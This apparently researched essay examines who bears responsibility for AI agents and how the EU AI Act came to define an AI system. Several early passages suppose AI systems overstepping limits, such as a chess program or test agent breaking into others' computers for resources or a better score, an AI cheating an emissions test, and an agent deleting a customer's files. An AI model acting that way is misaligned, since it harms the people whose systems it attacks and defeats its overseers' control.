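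Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that it is a mistake to look for agency inside the machine, because agency is something people ascribe to each other in social life and makes no sense without accountability. They compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included some control over behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours. They warn of "agency washing", in which companies use the supposed personhood of their AI agents to avoid liability. They also doubt that these products are agents in the full sense, since it sounds absurd to give an AI agent a present and expect one back.

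The gift question is a good test of whether people treat software as a member of society, but it doesn't test what the software can do. An agent could fail that test and still pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess program that broke into computers to get more resources for playing chess. Johnson and Verdicchio dismissed this scenario in 2017, arguing that someone would have to give a chess program such abilities and that such behaviour was impossible for the foreseeable future. The second objection is weaker now that AI agents can write and run their own programs, though people still decide what access to give them.

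Leufer's usual rewriting would fail if, for example, a company tested an agent and the agent broke into another firm's computers to get a better score, although nobody had told it to. "The company's staff used a computer program to break into another firm" would be false if it implied that they had intended the attack. "An agent that the company was testing broke into another firm" would be accurate, and readers would still know which company to question.

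Responsibility can stay with people even when a system pursues a goal. A dog has goals of its own, but its owner may have to pay when it bites someone. Johnson and Verdicchio make the point by imagining that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and asks it to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive. The AI comes up with the same cheat the engineers used. The managers would then have to explain what they had asked for, and the AI's designers would have to explain whether they had ruled out illegal solutions.

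Deciding which people are responsible can be much harder. When an agent deletes a customer's files, the cause may lie with the company that trained the model, the business that gave the agent access or the employee who typed a careless instruction. Johnson and Verdicchio admit that responsibility becomes harder to trace as human decisions become more distant from what the system does.

### From the argument to policy

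The draft AI Act of 2021 placed nearly all its duties on providers. "Users", the organisations now called deployers, had to do little more than follow the instructions, keep records and report problems. In its *submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Access Now called this a significant loophole. It argued that a provider can't foresee every risk, because much depends on where and why someone uses the system. Matthias had started from a similar observation about foresight, but Access Now concluded that users should have duties as well.

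The organisation wanted every user of a high-risk system to assess its effects before using it, through either the assessment that data protection law already required or a new human rights assessment. It also wanted the EU's public database to list where organisations used high-risk systems, as well as which systems were on sale. Knowing that admissions software is on the European market does little for a rejected student, who needs to know whether a particular university uses it. The submission lists Leufer as the contact person, but it sets out the organisation's position.

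Access Now got part of what it asked for. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems. Neither requirement applies to a private employer that screens job applicants with AI.

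In June 2026 Access Now addressed the question of responsibility again in its *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare* (2026) credits the text to Access Now and Amnesty International, and Leufer is not among the individual signatories. However, he is quoted in Access Now's press release, *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, calling for "real accountability" from AI companies that profit from military contracts.

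Access Now and Amnesty International argue that armies dilute human responsibility for killing when they use AI to generate targets, and that anyone who deploys a system used to commit international crimes must face criminal responsibility. But they warn that these systems are so opaque that it may be impossible to attribute responsibility for errors, and that a person who has to approve targets at great speed may approve them without properly checking them. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines or accept the gap in responsibility, and he considered stopping unrealistic. The two organisations demand that states stop using such systems for military targeting.

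## How the EU AI Act came to define an AI system

The AI Act imposes duties on people and organisations only if their software counts as an AI system. The EU institutions changed the definition of that term several times between 2020 and 2024. Three imaginary systems help show what each version covered.

A welfare office scores benefit claimants for fraud risk, using rules its staff wrote by hand. A claimant gets three points if two official registers give different addresses and two points for a recent change of bank account. The office investigates anyone with five or more points.

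A bank scores loan applicants by logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old. The bank gives an algorithm its records of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and the algorithm finds the weights (b₀, b₁ and b₂) that make this formula fit the records best:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

Here p is the probability that an applicant will default, x₁ is the number of payments the applicant has missed, and x₂ is the applicant's debts divided by yearly income. Suppose the weights are −3, 0.8 and 2. For someone with two missed payments and debts worth half a year's income, the sum in the brackets is −3 + 1.6 + 1 = −0.4, which the formula converts to a 40% risk of default. The arithmetic is hardly more complicated than the welfare office's, but no person chose the weights.

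An employer ranks CVs using a neural network, a machine learning model with many such weights arranged in layers. The developer trained the network on past hiring decisions.

### The white paper and the first draft

In its white paper of February 2020, the Commission described AI as technologies that "combine data, algorithms and computing power". Leufer's page on AI Myths quotes members of ALLAI, a Dutch AI alliance, who objected that this description fits every piece of software ever written. Leufer called such vagueness untenable for anyone designing regulation. All three systems would qualify, and so would a tool that syncs two calendars. The criticism is a little harsh, since the Commission offered the phrase as a simple description and said that a future law would need a more precise definition.

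The draft Act of April 2021 had a more definite test. Software was AI if it generated outputs for a given objective and its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I, such as machine learning, logic programming, expert systems or statistical approaches. The CV screener would have qualified as machine learning, and the credit score at least as a statistical approach. The fraud score was less clearly covered, since someone could call it an expert system because it applies the knowledge of experienced staff, but adding up points is not obviously any of the listed techniques.

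### The Council's narrower version

AI associations and several member states thought the draft far too broad. Much ordinary software uses statistical methods, and a company that used them in a spreadsheet didn't expect to need legal advice about AI. In November 2021 the Council proposed that, to count as AI, a system must also infer how to reach its objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling. The CV screener would still have counted, and probably the credit score too, because its formula is a model that an algorithm derived from data. The fraud score would not have counted unless adding up points is a form of reasoning.

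Access Now protested with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions. In their joint statement of 23 November, *EU policy makers* (Access Now, 2021), they argued that a system's effect on people matters rather than the type of technology. Public authorities already used fairly simple software to manage welfare payments and unemployment training, and companies used it to judge creditworthiness. They demanded that the definition cover every "highly consequential, software-based automated system". They addressed the "European Council", the body of heads of state and government, but meant the Council of the EU.

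About a week later, Access Now and over 110 other organisations called on lawmakers to keep the definition broad and make many other changes. In Access Now's press release, Leufer commented on the recommendations as a whole. He said the EU had a unique chance to set the global standard for AI regulation, as it had for data protection, and urged lawmakers to adopt them.

Another argument in the joint statement is that if only advanced techniques count as AI, companies can avoid the law by choosing simpler ones. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a similar argument in Wired in 2022, in *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. She added that a company that wanted the prestige of "real" AI would have a reason to build something needlessly complicated and opaque. Under a broad definition, neither company gains by its choice. A push towards simpler software would not be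 all bad, however, since a claimant can check and dispute a list of points more easily than the output of a neural network.

### The final wording

Article 3(1) of the Act as adopted in 2024 follows the OECD's wording and does not list techniques. Under this definition, an AI system runs on machines, has some level of autonomy and may continue to adapt after release. It has objectives, stated or unstated, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

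Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes inference as what separates AI from simpler software. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", which seems to rule out the fraud score, but it includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", whose rules people also write. Data Protection Report, a blog by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, points out this contradiction. The credit score and the CV screener fit the recital's description of AI because an algorithm derived each model from data.

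The Commission had to publish guidelines on the definition and asked for comments first. Caterina Rodelli filed Access Now's response, *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines*, in December 2024. Access Now opposed any further definition of "autonomy", because a system's level of autonomy doesn't determine what it does to people's rights, and any precise threshold would be arbitrary. It wanted "inference" to cover every valid way of deriving a conclusion, including the logical rules of expert systems. It also recommended presuming that all algorithmic and predictive systems fall within the Act.

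Access Now's example of a simple system that did harm was SyRI, which the Dutch government used to combine records from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government said SyRI was not self-learning, but the judges couldn't check because the government had kept the risk model secret. This supports Access Now's presumption, since a test based on technique is hard to apply when only the operator knows the technique. However, the court didn't need a definition of AI to stop SyRI.

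### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. Under the guidelines, the autonomy requirement excludes very few systems, much as Access Now had wanted. A system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no person controlled manually or specified exactly, and even the fraud score meets that test. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the definition's inference requirement.

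The guidelines don't resolve the contradiction over rules that people write. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but excludes "basic data processing" by fixed, human-programmed rules, so the fraud score is excluded. The welfare office could instead write separate rules about who forms a household, whose income counts and which incomes are too high, and have a program work out which rules to combine for each claimant. That program would resemble an expert system and might count as AI, even though the same staff had written every rule.

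The Commission is no clearer about chess. It excludes a program that searches through possible moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules, which is essentially how Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Yet it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI.

The most disputed passage could decide whether the bank's credit score is covered. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex, summarised it as excluding systems based on logistic regression, as banks had requested (*AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, 2025). Data Protection Report wrote only that these methods "could fall out of scope", but added that the effect could be enormous because lenders and insurers commonly use them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued instead that logistic regression remains covered when it helps to make decisions about people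 (*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, 2025).

The passage excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, the exclusion covers software that speeds up a regression, but not every use of regression. The Commission's detailed examples fit this reading. One uses machine learning to speed up weather simulations, and another uses it to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. But the Commission then says "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing, and "models" sounds more like the regressions themselves.

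ICCL relies on a later paragraph, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". A credit score is a decision-making model, so the exclusion should not apply. Other parts of the guidelines support this reading. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning from examples that people have labelled, and the bank's algorithm learned from loans labelled as repaid or not. The guidelines also exclude simple prediction systems, but their examples only calculate an average, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's, while the bank's formula distinguishes between applicants. Annex III also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and that entry would achieve little if one of the industry's standard methods didn't count as AI.

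ICCL's reading is therefore better, but a bank's lawyers could still make a case from the Commission's wording. ICCL also objects to two of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems. One is that a method may be basic data processing if people have used it for many years. This would write the AI effect into law, since a technique would stop being AI once it became familiar. The other is that some machine learning systems fall outside the definition "due to" their performance, if a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

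The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, repeat that a system must first meet the definition in Article 3(1) and that not every automated decision system does. In June, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reported that financial companies still struggled to apply the definition. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July, left Article 3(1) unchanged.

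### Turning a neural network into rules

Access Now's strongest argument against a technical test was that companies could evade it. Its consultation answer cited the TREPAN algorithm as evidence that developers can convert a neural network into rules that do the same job. If the Act excluded rule-based software, an employer could convert its CV screener into rules and continue as before.

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN in the 1990s as a way to make neural networks understandable. The algorithm runs a trained network on many cases, some real and some invented, and records the outputs. It then builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions, that matches those outputs as often as possible. For the CV screener, the first question in the tree might be whether an applicant has been out of work for more than a year, with later questions depending on the answer.

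The tree only approximates the network. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, it matched the network's output in most cases but not all, so "functionally equivalent" is an overstatement. Many networks can in principle be converted exactly, but the resulting tree can have too many branches to be simple. An approximate copy could still do the same harm. If the network had learned to reject women who had taken time off to raise children, a tree that matched its output 95% of the time would probably reject most of them too.

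The copied rules are also not "defined solely by natural persons", because one algorithm derived the network from past hiring decisions and another derived the tree from the network. The Commission's guidelines cover how a system was built as well as how it runs, and they limit "basic data processing" to software that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The converted CV screener should therefore still count as AI.

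This would be harder to enforce. An inspector who found only a list of rules could not tell whether a person or an algorithm had come up with them, unless the company had kept records. Staff could also study the tree, rewrite its main rules in their own words and say they had defined the rules themselves. Access Now's presumption would help, because the company would have to show where the rules came from.

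### Too broad in 2020, too narrow afterwards

In 2020 Leufer criticised a definition of AI for covering all software. In 2021 the organisation he worked for demanded a broad definition, and by 2024 it wanted the Commission to presume that all algorithmic and predictive systems were covered. Practically all software runs on algorithms, so this presumption would be almost as broad as the wording he had called untenable.

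A broad definition need not be vague, which resolves part of the conflict. "All software" is a very broad category, but people can easily tell what belongs in it. Leufer complained of vagueness, but the ALLAI objection he cited as evidence was about breadth.

Access Now and AlgorithmWatch gave a better explanation in their 2021 statement. They noted that the Act sets most of its requirements for a limited list of uses, and argued that this works only with a broad definition. A calendar tool that meets the definition still avoids those requirements because its use isn't on the list, but a welfare scoring tool that falls outside the definition avoids them even if its use is listed. Lawyers already tend to consider the use first. Data Protection Report advises companies to check whether a tool has a regulated use and, only if it does, to ask whether it is AI.

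This only partly defends Leufer's criticism, because the white paper had also proposed to confine most duties to high-risk uses, and he could have made the same allowance for its broad phrase. He may have changed his mind, or judged the phrase only as a definition. The 2021 demand is fairly easy to reconcile with his page, since the demand covered only automated systems with serious consequences. The 2024 answer dropped that limit and relied on the list of uses to keep ordinary software out. But Rodelli filed it for the organisation, so it is weak evidence that Leufer himself changed his mind.

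### Few duties and an exemption

In his interview on The Good Robot, Leufer said of a system that meets the definition, "you're in scope, but you have no requirements". The main duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission likewise says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. This is very nearly right, but the Act's bans apply to any AI system, and every provider and deployer must do something to improve its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the EU weakened in July 2026.

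Leufer considers this risk-based approach a mistake. The EU's data protection law gives people rights over their personal data whether a company uses it for something trivial or important. Under the AI Act, a system outside the risk categories "gets off scot free", although harm depends on context and can come from a combination of seemingly harmless systems. He blames the Commission's choice on years of lobbying against the data protection law. But if every AI system carried duties, as in his alternative, the definition would matter more, and companies would have had a stronger reason to fight for a narrow one. Data protection law avoids this problem because it applies to personal data, whatever technique a company uses.

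Leufer was angrier about the exemption in Article 6. He first saw a version of it among Parliament's amendments, under which a system with a use listed in Annex III would be high-risk only if its provider also decided that it posed a risk. He called it "the worst amendment ever" and thought it could never pass. According to Leufer, Parliament's own legal service found it unworkable and someone leaked that opinion, but lawmakers kept the exemption.

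The final version of the exemption, Article 6(3), applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour, can never use the exemption, so credit scoring and CV screening systems don't qualify.

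In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), software that extracts information from CVs can be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants is high-risk even with a human reviewer. DLA Piper notes that a provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into several harmless-looking tools. Leufer is right that companies make the first judgement themselves, but the Act's final text gives them much less freedom than the amendment he first saw.

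Providers that exempt themselves must register the system and record their reasons. Leufer called registration "a little safeguard" that leaves campaigners to track down everyone who has used the exemption. Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public can't see. The July 2026 law kept the registration requirement, which an open letter had defended that February, but postponed the duties for systems in Annex III. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).
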